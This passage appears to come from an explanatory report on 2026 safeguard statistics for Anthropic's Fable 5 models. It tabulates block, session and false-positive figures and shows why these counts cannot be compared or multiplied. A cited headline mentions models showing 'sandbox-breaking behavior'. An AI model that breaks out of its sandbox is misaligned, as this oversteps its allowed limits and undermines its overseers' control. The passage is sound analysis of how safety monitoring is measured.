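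Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. The company said the safeguards were as robust as before, but the article gives no detection rate to support this.

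### Sessions, exchanges and blocks

The published figures for Fable 5 and its successors count different things:

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June | Under 5% | Sessions in which the safeguards triggered |
| August | Down about 85% | Biology requests passed to a weaker model |
| September | Down 60% | False positives in cybersecurity |
| November | Down about 55% | All blocks, compared with Fable 5.1 |

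The September figure covers only false positives, while the November one covers every block, including blocks of real attacks. The two 60% cuts in cybersecurity therefore can't be multiplied to conclude that 16% of the original number remains.

Even two figures about sessions may measure different things. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The share of sessions affected could stay the same despite that drop, for example if each affected session went from five interventions to two.

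The June figure also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of exchanges that Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged on live traffic, because it counts sessions rather than exchanges. If every exchange has the same independent chance of a flag, a rate of 5% per session means 0.26% per exchange in sessions of 20 exchanges, and 0.05% in sessions of 100. If flags cluster, the rate per exchange could be as high as 5%, with every exchange in the affected sessions flagged. Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't give the length of a typical session, and its figure of under 5% includes both correct flags and false alarms.
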